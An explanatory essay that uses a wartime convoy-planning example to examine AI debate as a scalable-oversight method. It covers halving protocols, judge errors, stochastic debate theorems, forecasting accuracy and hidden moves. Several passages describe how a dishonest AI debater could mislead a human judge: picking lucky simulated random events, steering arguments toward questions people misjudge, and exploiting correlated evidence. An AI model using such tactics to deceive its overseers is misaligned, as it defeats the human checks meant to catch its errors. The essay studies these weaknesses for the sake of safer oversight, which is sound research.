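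A commander can sometimes check a legal step without mastering the subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, full of terms the judge has never seen. The debaters narrow it to one inference, which the judge can check from its form alone. A commander can sometimes do the same with rules of engagement, the orders governing when forces may fire. Suppose the rules permit an escort to fire on any vessel that commits a hostile act, and an annex lists jamming a ship's radar as a hostile act. A commander who knows nothing about radar can see that the rules permit firing on a vessel that jams it. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this procedure, and they think experiments are needed to test whether people can judge such steps reliably.

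Other legal questions depend on facts the staff doesn't have yet. For example, whether an escort may fire on a fishing boat following the convoy depends on what the boat does. The lawyer can settle the rule before day 8, but someone on the bridge will have to apply it.

### Combat models

Suppose the staff's missile model predicts the loss of two out of six ships on the northern route, and B disputes the figure. B may claim that the model gives a different number when run on the agreed inputs. If the model is deterministic, the halving protocol can find the faulty step and the staff can check it. B may instead claim that the model predicts poorly what missiles do to convoys. The halving protocol doesn't help with that claim, because every step of the run may be correct.

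*The Base of Sand Problem* (Davis and Blumenthal, 1991) is the classic account of why the second dispute is so hard to settle. It draws on a 1989 workshop at RAND whose participants had all built and used military models. Davis and Blumenthal concluded that the US Department of Defense was coming to depend on combat models, including wargames, that in many cases stood "on a base of sand".

They give many examples. Ground-combat simulations calculated losses in detail but hid command, tactics and strategy in fixed assumptions, although history suggests that these matter at least as much. Some detailed models predicted loss rates far higher than any on record. Officers who played theatre-level wargames "learned" that an attack fails without a large advantage in numbers, because the models underestimated the effect of surprise and rapid manoeuvre. Military organisations often accepted a new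 model because it gave the same answers as the old one, only faster, or because it agreed with the impressions of the most senior officer involved.

Their most important point for debate, made in a footnote, is that the outcomes of battles have historically borne no relationship to the raw ratio of forces. Analysts can explain the outcomes only after adjusting for terrain, preparation, organisation and training, and some of these values may be unknown in advance. Models that make these adjustments can therefore be more useful for describing a battle afterwards than for predicting it. In the convoy debate, the loss estimate might depend on how alert the escort crews will be on the sixth night. A and B could narrow their dispute to that one value, and the judge would still have no way to look it up.

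Davis and Blumenthal question the word "validation" because it suggests more certainty than the subject allows. They want people to use models less as "answer machines" and more to explore possibilities and set out what is known. They think the office that sponsors a study must judge whether a model suits the study. In a debate, a question about a model's output therefore comes back to an expert's opinion of the model.

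Their criticism has limits. They set aside logistics and engineering-level models, so it doesn't apply to the convoy's fuel ledger. Most of their cases concern land and air warfare in Europe and the Gulf, and a model of missiles against ships may do better, particularly where test firings supply data. The paper is also 35 years old.

Later sources suggest that the problem persisted after the Cold War. Davis (2010), in *Paradigm-Level Issues in M&S*, still urged modellers to include "soft factors" and to take uncertainty seriously from the start, and admitted that this went against common practice in organisations. The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017) returned to the base of sand problem and noted that a 1975 RAND study had already called for a major shift of talent from model building to empirical research. The institute has a stake in the argument because it champions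 historical data. Three analysts published a critical reply in a military operations research journal in 2018. The institute maintains that modellers have long known about the problem and have been slow to address it.

The most recent official review of wargaming is *Defense Analysis* (2023), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. GAO reported that none of the five military services it examined had standard education or qualifications for the people who run wargames. It found 13 quality principles in common use, but also barriers that kept organisations from seeing one another's wargame data. So a judge may have no standard credential to go by when two wargamers disagree, and may not be able to get the data from an earlier game. The findings don't show how often wargame results match later events.

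*It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, advocates wargaming but accepts that games cannot predict the future. It values them for bringing out trade-offs and rare, high-consequence events. A judge could reasonably use a game in that way. The game might show that submarines could catch the convoy at the refuelling point, which would give the judge good reason to ask A what happens then, but it would not show how likely the submarines are to be there.

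### What the enemy will do

Forecasts about other governments are more accurate than this might suggest. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts covered the Middle East and Africa and gave each forecast a numerical probability. A typical forecast gave a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Two experts from outside the analysts' division then established what had happened.

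Counting a probability above one half as a prediction that the event would occur, 94% of the forecasts were right. The forecasts explained 76% of the variance in outcomes, against about 20% for the best forecasters in Philip Tetlock's study of political experts. Mandel and Barnes also report that the analysts had a Brier score of 0.074. This score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always said 50% would score 0.25. The analysts erred mainly on the side of caution, since events they called likely happened even more often than they said.

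A follow-up study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined another 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports that expressed probability in words. The 2,013 forecasts that could be scored were again very accurate but underconfident. The study found no evidence that the analysts did well mainly because their topics were easy.

These are impressive results, and they count against the view that enemy intention is unknowable. But the convoy's question differs from the ones the analysts answered. Mandel and Barnes left out conditional forecasts, of the form "if X happens, then Y is likely", which made up 15% of the 3,881 judgements they collected. The commander needs a conditional forecast of what the submarines will do if the convoy sails south. The Canadian forecasts concerned wars, alliances and elections months ahead, whereas the commander needs the positions of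 a few vessels over about two weeks. And for about a fifth of the numerical forecasts, the experts couldn't say clearly afterwards whether the event had occurred. If B wins a debate by claiming that the enemy "will contest the southern route", it may be just as hard to say later whether B was right.

It also matters a great deal who answers. The Canadian analysts were too cautious, but the national security officials surveyed by Jeffrey Friedman of Dartmouth College were far too confident. About 1,900 officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners gave over 60,000 assessments of present facts and future events. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only about 60% of the time, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025).

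Working conditions probably explain part of the difference. The Canadian forecasts came from regional specialists, passed through a manager's review and usually drew on wide consultation, whereas Friedman's officials answered a survey. Mandel and Barnes suggest that having to defend a forecast to sceptical colleagues makes analysts more careful. A staff officer who has to rule on a leaf question before day 8 may be closer to the survey respondents, unless the command has time to have its intelligence staff assess the question.

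Even then, the commander has to interpret the answer. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* examined a study in which analysts estimated the probabilities implied by intelligence reports. Their estimates correlated strongly with their own forecasts. If a report calls a submarine move "possible", an officer may read the word as a warning or as reassurance, depending on whether they already expected the move.

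A further difficulty arises when no single report decides the question. Suppose the odds that the submarines will go south are even at first, and each of three reports would triple those odds on its own. If the reports are independent, the odds become 27 to 1, or about 96%. If all three repeat the same intercepted message, the odds are only 3 to 1, or 75%. The judge could check each report separately and find nothing wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that debate may fail on questions of this sort in AI safety research, because existing protocols have no good way to combine correlated evidence. B can point out the common source only if it knows about it, and intelligence services often conceal their sources even from their own planners.

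### When two experts disagree

Under deep uncertainty, the oracle may have no single answer. Two competent people with the same evidence may answer differently without either making a mistake that the other could point out.

Davis and Blumenthal describe real cases. In 1989, NATO wanted to know how few divisions it could keep in Central Europe and still hold the line. Analysts' estimates ranged from 15 to 45, and the people presenting them did not at first mention the uncertainties or the conflict with other estimates. Officers and analysts also disagreed about whether the A-10 should be the first or the last aircraft cut if the force shrank. Theatre-level simulations couldn't settle that argument, because most or all of them left out some of the effects of air power, though in different ways.

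Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem for uncertain judgement allows split opinions on individual steps, because the oracle can answer yes with some probability. A could state that half the staff would accept the risk on the southern route, and the judge could confirm this by asking them. But the theorem only covers questions on which the whole computation outputs yes more than two-thirds of the time or less than one-third. If the decision to approve the plan depends only on this evenly split answer, the computation outputs yes half the time, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

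The verdict also depends on who is in the pool. If the commander asks submariners, four in five might reject the southern route. Logistics officers might approve it by the same margin, because they worry more about the garrison. Asking more people gives a better estimate of how opinion divides within each group, but it doesn't help the commander decide which group to ask. In the theorems, the oracle is fixed before the debate begins, whereas a headquarters has to choose whom to ask, and that choice may decide the outcome.

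The debaters could instead agree that the question is too uncertain to answer. Irving and colleagues would accept that result because they think honest ignorance is fine, while a successful lie could be disastrous. They also warn that debate becomes useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nobody can know anything for certain. A headquarters would notice if its planners pleaded ignorance about every plan, but would have more trouble noticing if they claimed to know too much and no opponent could show it.

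### When the staff is wrong together

A judge's errors are systematic if they lean in the same direction on a certain kind of question. Adding more judges tends to cancel out random errors but not systematic ones. Suppose nine officers vote on a leaf question. If each has an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 73% of the time. If a common misconception lowers each officer's chance to 40%, the majority is right only about 27% of the time, so the commander would do better to ask one officer.

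Friedman's results suggest that this worry is realistic. His article *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports that the officials were especially prone to accepting untrue statements (false positives). According to Dartmouth, the overconfidence was consistent across civilians and military personnel, men and women, and US and non-US citizens, so a more varied panel would not remove it. Training might, since two minutes of it significantly improved the officials' performance. Irving and colleagues also hoped that people could learn to judge better, and proposed giving more weight to better judges and working out which questions people can't judge with confidence.

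Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can cause them to make systematic errors when they supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In a debate, a commander who already prefers the southern route may need less evidence to accept A's last step than B's.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether debate could still work if the oracle gave wrong answers to a limited set of questions, chosen either at random or in the worst possible way, but they have no theorem for either case. In a later comment, Irving explains that this problem comes before any question about the rules of debate, because debate is a shortcut through a very large process of human evaluation. If people's biases would make the full process go wrong, even a perfect shortcut would reach the same wrong result.

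Benjamin Hilton and Irving, of the UK's AI Security Institute, propose a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). They assume that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, and that nobody knows which ones. B may then choose up to that fraction of all questions and replace the judge's answers to them with any answers it likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, A can win only with an argument that survives every such replacement.

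For the convoy, B might replace the port official's answer about the second tanker's contract. A would lose if the plan depended on this answer alone. A could still win if the plan had other support, such as the tanker's sailing orders and the other fleet's schedule, and B couldn't replace all of those answers as well. The rule therefore rewards plans that don't depend on one person's answer and plans that still work if the staff has misread the submarines.

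The scope of "all questions" is much less clear. Suppose a headquarters handles 10,000 factual questions a year and ε is 1%, so B could replace the answers to 100 of them. If the convoy plan raises only 60 questions, B could replace every answer that the plan depends on, and even a sound plan would lose. A commenter on the post raises the same difficulty with an example from computability theory, in which the answers relevant to one problem are a tiny share of all possible answers.

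Counting only the questions that come up in debates would avoid this, but it requires a stronger assumption. Hilton and Irving point out that trained debaters may steer towards questions that people rarely meet, and that most of these could be among the small fraction that people get wrong. A staff that gets 1% of its everyday questions wrong might get half wrong when a clever planner chooses which ones to end debates on. Bowkis and colleagues expect a similar problem in AI-generated safety research, because training pressure would concentrate mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

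B also couldn't list every answer it distrusts, because the list would be far too long. Hilton and Irving suggest freezing a copy of B at the start and asking it about each question as it arises, much as in cross-examination. But the copy would have to work out a great deal in advance, and they are unsure how to avoid that.

Another commenter asks how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known correct answer. One suggestion is to pay larger teams of experts to spend more time on the questions, and see how often their answers overturn the ordinary ones. Another is to raise ε until debate stops producing useful results and then lower it a little, though its proposer concedes that this "isn't amazing". A headquarters could try the first method on questions about port depths and tanker contracts. On questions about enemy intentions, a larger team may share the smaller team's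 misconceptions, so agreement between them would be little help in estimating how often both are wrong.

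## What happens when outcomes are noisy and late?

A staff that answered every question correctly could still approve a bad convoy plan, because the voyage depends on chance. Irving and colleagues point out that the halving protocol fails in this case, because a dishonest debater can choose the random events in a simulation to suit its claim.

### A lucky voyage

Suppose the convoy takes the southern route in a stormy month. Each day has a one-in-three chance of calm seas, whatever the weather was the day before, and on a rough day the ships cover only half the usual distance. A passage that takes 16 days in calm seas then takes 24 days on average. The ships sail on day 8, so they typically arrive around day 32, two days late. They meet the day 30 deadline in only about 16% of voyages.

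Planner A nevertheless claims that they will arrive on day 24, and supports this with a simulated voyage in which all sixteen days are calm. The chance of sixteen calm days in a row is one in 43 million, but Planner B finds no false step, because a calm day is ordinary and each day's position follows correctly from the last. Whichever half B disputes, the argument ends on a valid step and A wins.

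B could point out that about five calm days would be normal. Irving and colleagues consider this kind of defence, in which the honest side points to a quantity that changes implausibly because its random fluctuations don't cancel out. It works here because A's trick is crude. A more careful A could assume a little good luck in each of several factors, such as currents, engine repairs, loading times and enemy patrols, so that no single total looked odd. Irving and colleagues doubt that B can always find a quantity that exposes this.

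B could also show the judge a second voyage, just as plausible day by day, that ends on day 32. This would show that one voyage can't settle the question. But a dishonest B could respond to a typical voyage the same way, by picking an unlucky one. In both cases, the judge would see two plausible voyages with opposite endings.

### Fixing the random numbers

Simulation software usually generates random events from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same events. If the question specifies the seed, the simulation becomes deterministic and the 2018 theorem applies again.

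However, the debaters now have to know what weather that seed produces and what each storm does to the ships. Irving and colleagues think realistic AI systems probably couldn't learn to play this game, especially in a chaotic environment, where tiny differences at the start soon become large ones. A planner can learn from experience that a third of days are calm, but not that a certain seed puts a storm on day 19. It could run the software to find out, but it can't do that for a forecast it reasoned out in words.

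One seed also gives only one voyage, and the commander wants to know how often the plan works. The staff could fix 1,000 seeds and have the planners debate how many of those voyages arrive on time. As in the debate about prime numbers, about ten rounds of halving would reduce the dispute to a single voyage. Irving and colleagues point out that even a debate about a simple average must be this long, and that people must be able to understand how the debaters divide the data. Numbered simulation runs are easy to divide, but "all comparable convoys in past wars" would be much harder. The verdict would apply only to the simulation, and the real sea might be calm less often than one day in three.

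### The 2023 repair

Brown-Cohen and colleagues take the choice of random events away from A. In the protocol behind their Theorem 6.2, A must state probabilities, and both debaters draw the random events together. They go through the computation one step at a time:

1. A states the probability that the next step comes out "yes", given the earlier results that bear on it.
2. A and B each pick a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If the result is no larger than A's stated probability, the step comes out "yes".
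3. B may stop the debate and challenge the probability that A has just stated. The judge then samples that step many times. A loses if the observed frequency is too far from the stated probability, and otherwise wins.
4. If B never stops the debate, the last step gives the verdict.

For one day of the voyage, A might state a one-in-three chance of calm. If A picks 0.62 and B picks 0.85, the sum is 1.47, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.47, which is more than one-third, so the day is rough. A can't arrange a calm day because it doesn't know B's number. As long as one of them picks at random, the result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If A instead claims a 90% chance of calm, B can stop the debate and the judge can check the weather records.

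If nobody stops the debate, the verdict comes from one fairly drawn voyage, so an honest planner can lose through bad luck. An honest planner defending a plan that works 70% of the time would lose about 30% of such debates. This guarantee is weaker than in the deterministic theorems, where the honest side always wins. An honest A wins with probability at least 3/5 if the plan works more than two-thirds of the time, and a dishonest A wins with probability at most 2/5 if it works less than one-third of the time. The staff can repeat the debate and take the majority verdict. About 65 independent debates would reduce the chance of a wrong verdict to roughly 5%.

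### When small errors add up

Sampling never measures a probability exactly, so A can overstate each one slightly without being caught. In a computation of a million steps, errors of about one in a million per step can add up to a large change in the final answer. Theorem 6.2 therefore assumes that the computation is K-Lipschitz, which means that

|P′ − P| < K × δ

P is the true probability that the computation ends in "yes", P′ is what that probability would be if some of the step probabilities were wrong, and δ is the largest error in any step. Errors of one percentage point in the steps move the final probability by less than one point if K is 1, but could move it by almost ten points if K is 10.

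The number of questions the judge must ask grows with the square of K. Running the whole computation once takes at most one question per step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues claim a real saving only when K is well below the square root of the number of steps. For a million steps, K would have to be well below 1,000. The best case is a constant K, because the judge's work then hardly grows as the computation gets longer.

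Military plans often depend on several steps that must all succeed. Suppose the convoy plan has 20 steps, including the loading, the tanker's release from port and the meeting at sea, and that each has the same chance of success, independent of the others. The plan's chance of success is then that chance raised to the 20th power.

| Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all 20 succeed |
|---|---|
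| 100% | 100% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 98% | 67% |
| 97% | 54% |
| 95% | 36% |

Few officers could say whether a tanker has a 97% or a 99% chance of being ready, but the difference matters in a plan with 20 such steps. If the steps are independent and must all succeed, the plan has about an 82% chance of success at 99% per step, but only 54% at 97%. The theorem gives no guarantee at 97%, because 54% lies between one-third and two-thirds.

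In the table, raising each step's chance of success from 99% to 100% raises the plan's chance by 18 points, so K must be at least 18. K gets close to 20 when the steps are nearly certain to succeed. The square root of 20 is about 4.5, which cancels the saving. K can never be much larger than the number of steps, so a chain like this is close to the worst case.

Replacing debate with another method wouldn't remove the difficulty. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) have the judge question a single AI system, because they doubt that two debaters will be equally able or that one of them will be truthful. But if the result depends on every answer being correct, the judge has to check every answer. They therefore restrict the method to robust computations, whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the answers change, so that the judge needs to check only a few. They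 argue that any computation based on human judgement should be robust, since people make mistakes. The robustness requirement is closely related to the stability condition that Li and colleagues use.

A commander can make a plan more robust by giving it slack. Suppose six ships sail and each has an independent 90% chance of arriving. If the garrison needs all six cargoes, the plan succeeds 53% of the time, and lowering each ship's chance to 88% reduces that by almost seven points. If the garrison needs only four, the plan succeeds 98% of the time, and the same change reduces that by only one point. K is then about 1.6. The slack makes the plan more likely to work and its chance of success easier to judge, but the commander has to put two extra ships at risk.

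### Twenty million samples

The published protocol specifies how many samples the judge should take when B challenges a probability. It sets d to 150 × K, rounded up, and asks for

192 × d² × log 100

samples. When K is 1, d is 150 and d² is 22,500. The proof implies a natural logarithm, so log 100 is about 4.6 and the judge needs about 20 million samples. With that many samples of one step, the judge could instead have run the whole 20-step plan a million times. When K is 20, the figure rises to about 8 billion.

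These constants are loose and are not a practical requirement. The formula squares d, so a proof that worked with 15 × K instead of 150 × K would reduce the required samples to a hundredth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a version of the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Its constants are different, and they advise readers who are unsure to trust the Lean constants. According to its documentation, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean version proves that the protocol gives correct verdicts but measures time only by the number of questions to the oracle. It also defines the Lipschitz condition slightly differently.

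Even with better constants, the judge would need many repetitions. In 500 trials, a step with a 99% chance of success fails about 5 times, and a step with a 97% chance fails about 15 times. A judge using 500 trials to tell the two apart would still be wrong about one time in twenty, and no staff has seen 500 attempts at the same meeting between a convoy and a tanker.

### One war, one sample

The staff does have records for some steps. Forty years of daily weather reports for one month would give about 1,200 days to test A's claim about calm seas. Because storms last for several days, those days amount to fewer than 1,200 independent samples. Port logs show how long loading takes, and maintenance files show how often engines fail. A judge can sample steps like these as long as past conditions resemble present ones.

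The war happens only once, so nobody can send the same convoy past the same enemy 500 times to see how often it gets through. The judge could ask 500 officers instead, but this would measure only how many expect it to get through.

The real outcome, when it arrives, is weak evidence of whether the plan was good. Suppose the commander thinks it equally likely that the plan had an 82% or a 54% chance of success. If the convoy gets through, the probability that the plan had the higher chance rises only from 50% to 60%. If the convoy fails, that probability falls to 28%. A debate programme that learned only from real operations would need many of them to find out which of its verdicts had been sound.

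Theorem 6.2 also assumes that the oracle's answers are independent random draws, but the steps of a plan often fail for the same reason. One storm can delay the tanker and slow the convoy. The protocol can account for the storm if it is in the record, because A states each probability in light of the earlier results. But it can't account for an unrecorded cause, such as an enemy secretly reading the convoy's radio messages. Many steps would then become riskier at once, and the planners may not know why.

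Correlation between failures can make a plan more or less likely to succeed than it looks. Twenty steps with a 97% chance each all succeed 54% of the time if they are independent, but 97% of the time if they always fail together. Correlation makes backups less reliable. Two tankers that are each available 90% of the time give a 99% chance of having at least one if they are independent, but only 90% if the same storm would stop both. A planner who wants a backup to look convincing therefore has a reason to treat the tankers as independent, and a judge who checks each tanker's figure separately will find nothing wrong. Similarly, the convoy's two spare ships add less protection if one submarine could find all six.

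### Verdicts before outcomes

Delay is a problem even when chance plays little part. The commander has to decide by day 8, and the ships can't arrive by the southern route before day 24. The results of a whole campaign might take years. A debate can produce a verdict immediately because the judge rules on the arguments. But the planners are rewarded for convincing the judge, and if the judge is wrong, the correction comes late, if it comes at all.

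People may also disagree about whether an operation succeeded. Suppose three of the six ships reach the island. The garrison's commander may call this a success because the troops can eat for another month, while the navy may call it a failure because it lost three ships. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, describes similar problems with scoring old long-range forecasts. Many were too vague to be judged true or false, and for others the information needed was secret, untrustworthy or unavailable. The staff can avoid some of these problems by defining success before the ships sail, for example as four ships unloaded by midnight on day 30.

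Even a clear definition wouldn't let the commander fully check the planners' comparison of the two routes, because the convoy can take only one. If it sails south and loses two ships, nobody learns how many it would have lost in the north.

Longer argument doesn't reliably make up for missing outcomes. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had subject specialists and people with strong forecasting records discuss threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. Neither group materially changed the other's views, and they remained about as divided on long-run risks as they had been at the start. This result may not fully carry over to debate, which has to persuade only a judge, who may be more open-minded than a rival expert.

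### How far ahead people can forecast

The best evidence that people can forecast politics decades ahead comes from *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). In 1988 and 1997, specialists and generalists estimated the chances of certain events within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the researchers scored the forecasts in 2022. The researchers chose two things that change slowly, the set of nuclear-armed countries and national borders, to give the forecasters what they call a sporting chance.

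The specialists beat the generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports accuracy as the probability that a forecaster gave a higher risk to a case where the event happened than to one where it didn't. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. On nuclear weapons over 25 years, the specialists scored 0.97 and the generalists 0.89. Borders were harder to forecast, and even the five-year forecasts scored only 0.86.

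These scores show that some long-range forecasting is possible, but they measure only whether forecasters ranked the risks correctly. If the true chances of success were 99% for every safe step and 90% for every risky one, a forecaster who said 97% and 94% would get the same score as one who gave the true figures. The convoy calculation depends on the actual probabilities. Many of the questions were also fairly easy, such as whether North Korea was more likely than Iceland to build a bomb. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge small samples, crude measures of expertise and a schedule that left forecasters little time to think.

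They also discuss how people combine risks, which matters for any plan with many steps. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year and the years are independent, the chance over a century is about 63%. Someone who averages the yearly figures will say 1%. Earlier research has repeatedly found that people underestimate how quickly such risks accumulate. A judge who averaged the convoy's 20 steps at 99% would put the plan's chance of success at 99% instead of 82%.

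Tetlock and colleagues also rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The specialists' lead grew when Iran was counted as having acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, but disappeared when a nuclear war was counted as having happened. The ranking of forecasters can therefore depend on whether an event happened or only nearly happened, and a staff that compares its planners' records after one war has the same problem.

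### AI forecasters

AI systems now probably forecast about as well as the best people on at least one major test. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. According to Epoch AI, some of its questions come from prediction markets, and others are generated automatically from databases, including one that records armed conflict. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters still led by 0.017 on the Brier score, and the institute expected AI systems to catch up around November 2026. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that they probably already had.

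The institute cautions that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time. It also notes that the margins of error overlap and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that many questions concern weather, sports and financial data, where access to data helps AI systems more than good judgement does. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection matters for the convoy. Its earlier critique, *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026), reported that AI systems had their largest advantage on data series with short feedback loops, while superforecasters had their widest lead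 on market questions.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, points out that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for its market questions. By 11 August 2026, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, human and AI. Of those with enough resolved questions to assess, 442 did worse than the price they had been given, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. A good score on these questions may therefore show mainly that a system stays close to the market price, which a commander would not have when predicting where the submarines will be on day 16.

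*AI forecasting in 2026* reports older results from a different competition, in which a team of professional forecasters outscored a team of the best bots in all four quarterly comparisons from mid-2024 to mid-2025. One of those leads was not statistically significant. AI systems have improved a good deal since then, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

### What good forecasts could replace

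A forecaster is calibrated if the events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A calibrated forecaster, human or AI, could partly replace the samples that the judge can't collect. If B challenges A's claim that the tanker has a 99% chance of being ready, the judge could ask a forecaster with a long track record on port delays. The same approach could work for engine failures, the weather, or whether a neutral government will close a port, since each resembles many past cases with recorded outcomes.

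Calibration, however, is measured over many forecasts and doesn't guarantee that any single one is accurate. If 80% of past convoys arrived, a forecaster who gave every convoy an 80% chance would be well calibrated but no help in choosing a route. Even a forecaster with an excellent record, calibrated to within two or three points, can be unable to distinguish an 82% plan from a 54% one by multiplying the probabilities of 20 steps. The commander also has to judge how many ships the garrison is worth, which no forecast can determine.

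The staff could avoid the multiplication by asking for one forecast of the final result, such as the chance that four ships will unload by day 30 if the convoy sails south. This may well be more accurate than combining 20 separate estimates. But the commander would then rely on the forecaster's record instead of checking a step in an argument. That record would cover only plans that went ahead, because nobody can score the forecast for the northern route once the convoy has sailed south.

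## What happens when the enemy reacts to the plan?

The enemy will try to learn the convoy's route and guard it, so sending the convoy south may change where the submarines are, though it won't change the weather there. A forecast of submarine positions that was accurate for past convoys can therefore fail once the enemy finds out about this one.

### Wargaming as a debate

Debate suits this problem in some ways, because it can follow the same turns of action, reaction and counteraction as a staff wargame, with A making the convoy's moves and B the enemy's. The 2018 theorem covers perfect play in games with a limited number of turns, so in principle one debate could show the commander whether the plan has a counter to every move the enemy can make.

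Irving and colleagues regard AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play games by playing against itself, as a debate system in which the rules of Go replace the human judge. AlphaZero's success makes them more confident that debate can produce better-than-human performance.

In the convoy example, A might send the ships south, and B might respond by having the enemy move its submarines to the refuelling point. A then moves the refuelling 200 miles west. B replies that the tanker can't get there until day 19, when the ships will already have run out of fuel. The staff can check B's claim from the tanker's speed and the ships' fuel.

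If A has a good reply to every move the enemy can make, nobody in this exchange has to guess which one the enemy intends. The judge only needs to know what the enemy can do, such as whether its submarines can reach the refuelling point in time. That is often easier to establish than what an enemy commander is thinking.

### What Go has and war lacks

Unlike a Go player, a convoy commander cannot see the enemy's full position and has no agreement with the enemy on which moves are legal or how to score the outcome.

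Most moves in war are hidden. The staff doesn't know where the submarines are, and the enemy may not know when the ships sail. But B has read the whole plan, including the route, so it plays an enemy with perfect intelligence, which makes the plan look worse than it is.

War also has no complete list of legal moves. Suppose both planners assume that the enemy's submarines must return to port for fuel, but the enemy has secretly converted a merchant ship to refuel them at sea. Neither planner will consider refueling at sea, so A may have a reply to every move in the model and still lose the convoy.

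Finally, someone has to decide what each move achieves. The best-known example of this going wrong is Millennium Challenge 2002, a very large exercise run by US Joint Forces Command. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing force. Early in the exercise, he sank much of the simulated US fleet in a surprise attack with missiles and small boats. The controllers restored the ships and carried on, and later restricted what his force could do. Van Riper complained that the exercise was scripted. The command replied that it had other concepts to test and troops waiting to take part, which was a fair reason to continue. But the command later acknowledged in its own report that the restrictions had ensured a US victory. No theorem about debate protects against the same problem in planning, where a headquarters could overrule B's best move because the result is inconvenient.

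### A secret coin toss

A simplified version of the convoy example shows how much hidden moves matter. Suppose the convoy has a 0.9 chance of getting through if its route is unguarded and a 0.3 chance if the enemy guards it. The enemy has enough submarines to guard only one route and must choose without knowing where the ships will go.

| | Enemy guards north | Enemy guards south |
|---|---|---|
| Convoy sails north | 0.3 | 0.9 |
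| Convoy sails south | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Whether A proposes the northern or the southern route, B points out that the enemy can guard it, and the chance of success is 0.3. This is because A has to commit first and B answers knowing A's choice. If B had to name the guarded route first, A would pick the other one, and the chance of success would be 0.9. Neither order describes a convoy that sails in secret, because then each side chooses without knowing the other's choice.

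Game theorists handle secret choices with mixed strategies, in which a player chooses at random with set probabilities. If the commander tosses a fair coin, the enemy guards the right route only half the time, whatever it does. The chance of success is then

½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.6

No other method guarantees a higher chance of success. If the commander sails north with probability p, the chance of success is 0.9 − 0.6p when the enemy guards the north and 0.3 + 0.6p when it guards the south. The lower of the two is highest, at 0.6, when p is one half. If the enemy knew that the commander sailed north 70% of the time, it would guard the north and reduce the chance of success to 0.48.

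Debate over a named route therefore gives this plan half its true value. A commander who required at least an even chance of success would reject both routes and leave the garrison hungry, even though choosing the route by coin toss would give a 60% chance of success.

A can avoid this by proposing the coin toss as the plan. Whichever route B then names for the enemy to guard, the judge averages two numbers and gets 0.6. An honest B would endorse the claim.

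But the judge has to be careful about how the debaters divide the claim. Suppose A splits it into two cases, one for each side of the coin. B picks the case in which the ships go south and says that the enemy guards the south. That case is worth 0.3, and so is the other, which makes A's true claim of 0.6 look false. B's mistake is choosing where the enemy guards after seeing the coin, which the enemy can't do. With one coin, the judge can make B choose first. In a campaign with dozens of secret decisions, the judge would have to track what each side knew at every point, and could no longer check each part of the argument separately.

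Irving and colleagues suggest letting debaters make their statements simultaneously, to remove any advantage from going first or second. This would also suit the convoy game, since A could seal its route and B its guard before the judge opened both. They warn that a simultaneous game may be noisier or harder to learn. They also propose letting each debater see the other's internal activations from earlier turns, which would make intentional lies trivial to discover. This reveals nothing that optimal players need to hide in a game with visible moves, but it could do harm in the convoy game, where B might be able to read the route from A's activations before choosing the guard.

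### Keeping the secret

The coin toss gives the convoy a 0.6 chance of success only if the result stays secret. If the enemy has a chance r of learning the result in time, that chance becomes 0.6 − 0.3r. A 20% risk of a leak lowers it to 0.54, and a certain leak lowers it to 0.3, the same as for a named route.

B can therefore attack the randomised plan by arguing that the enemy will learn the route. A would have to answer with facts about how many people know the route, whether the enemy reads the convoy's radio traffic, and whether the ships' first day at sea reveals where they are going. Counterintelligence officers can check some of this, but successful codebreaking leaves few traces.

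The debate itself could cause the leak. In the dispute over the tanker, a staff officer telephoned a port to ask about a ship that only the southern plan needed, and anyone listening could have guessed the route. The staff could make similar enquiries for both routes so that the calls don't reveal which one was chosen. They should also toss the coin after the debate, so that neither the planners nor the transcript can reveal the result.

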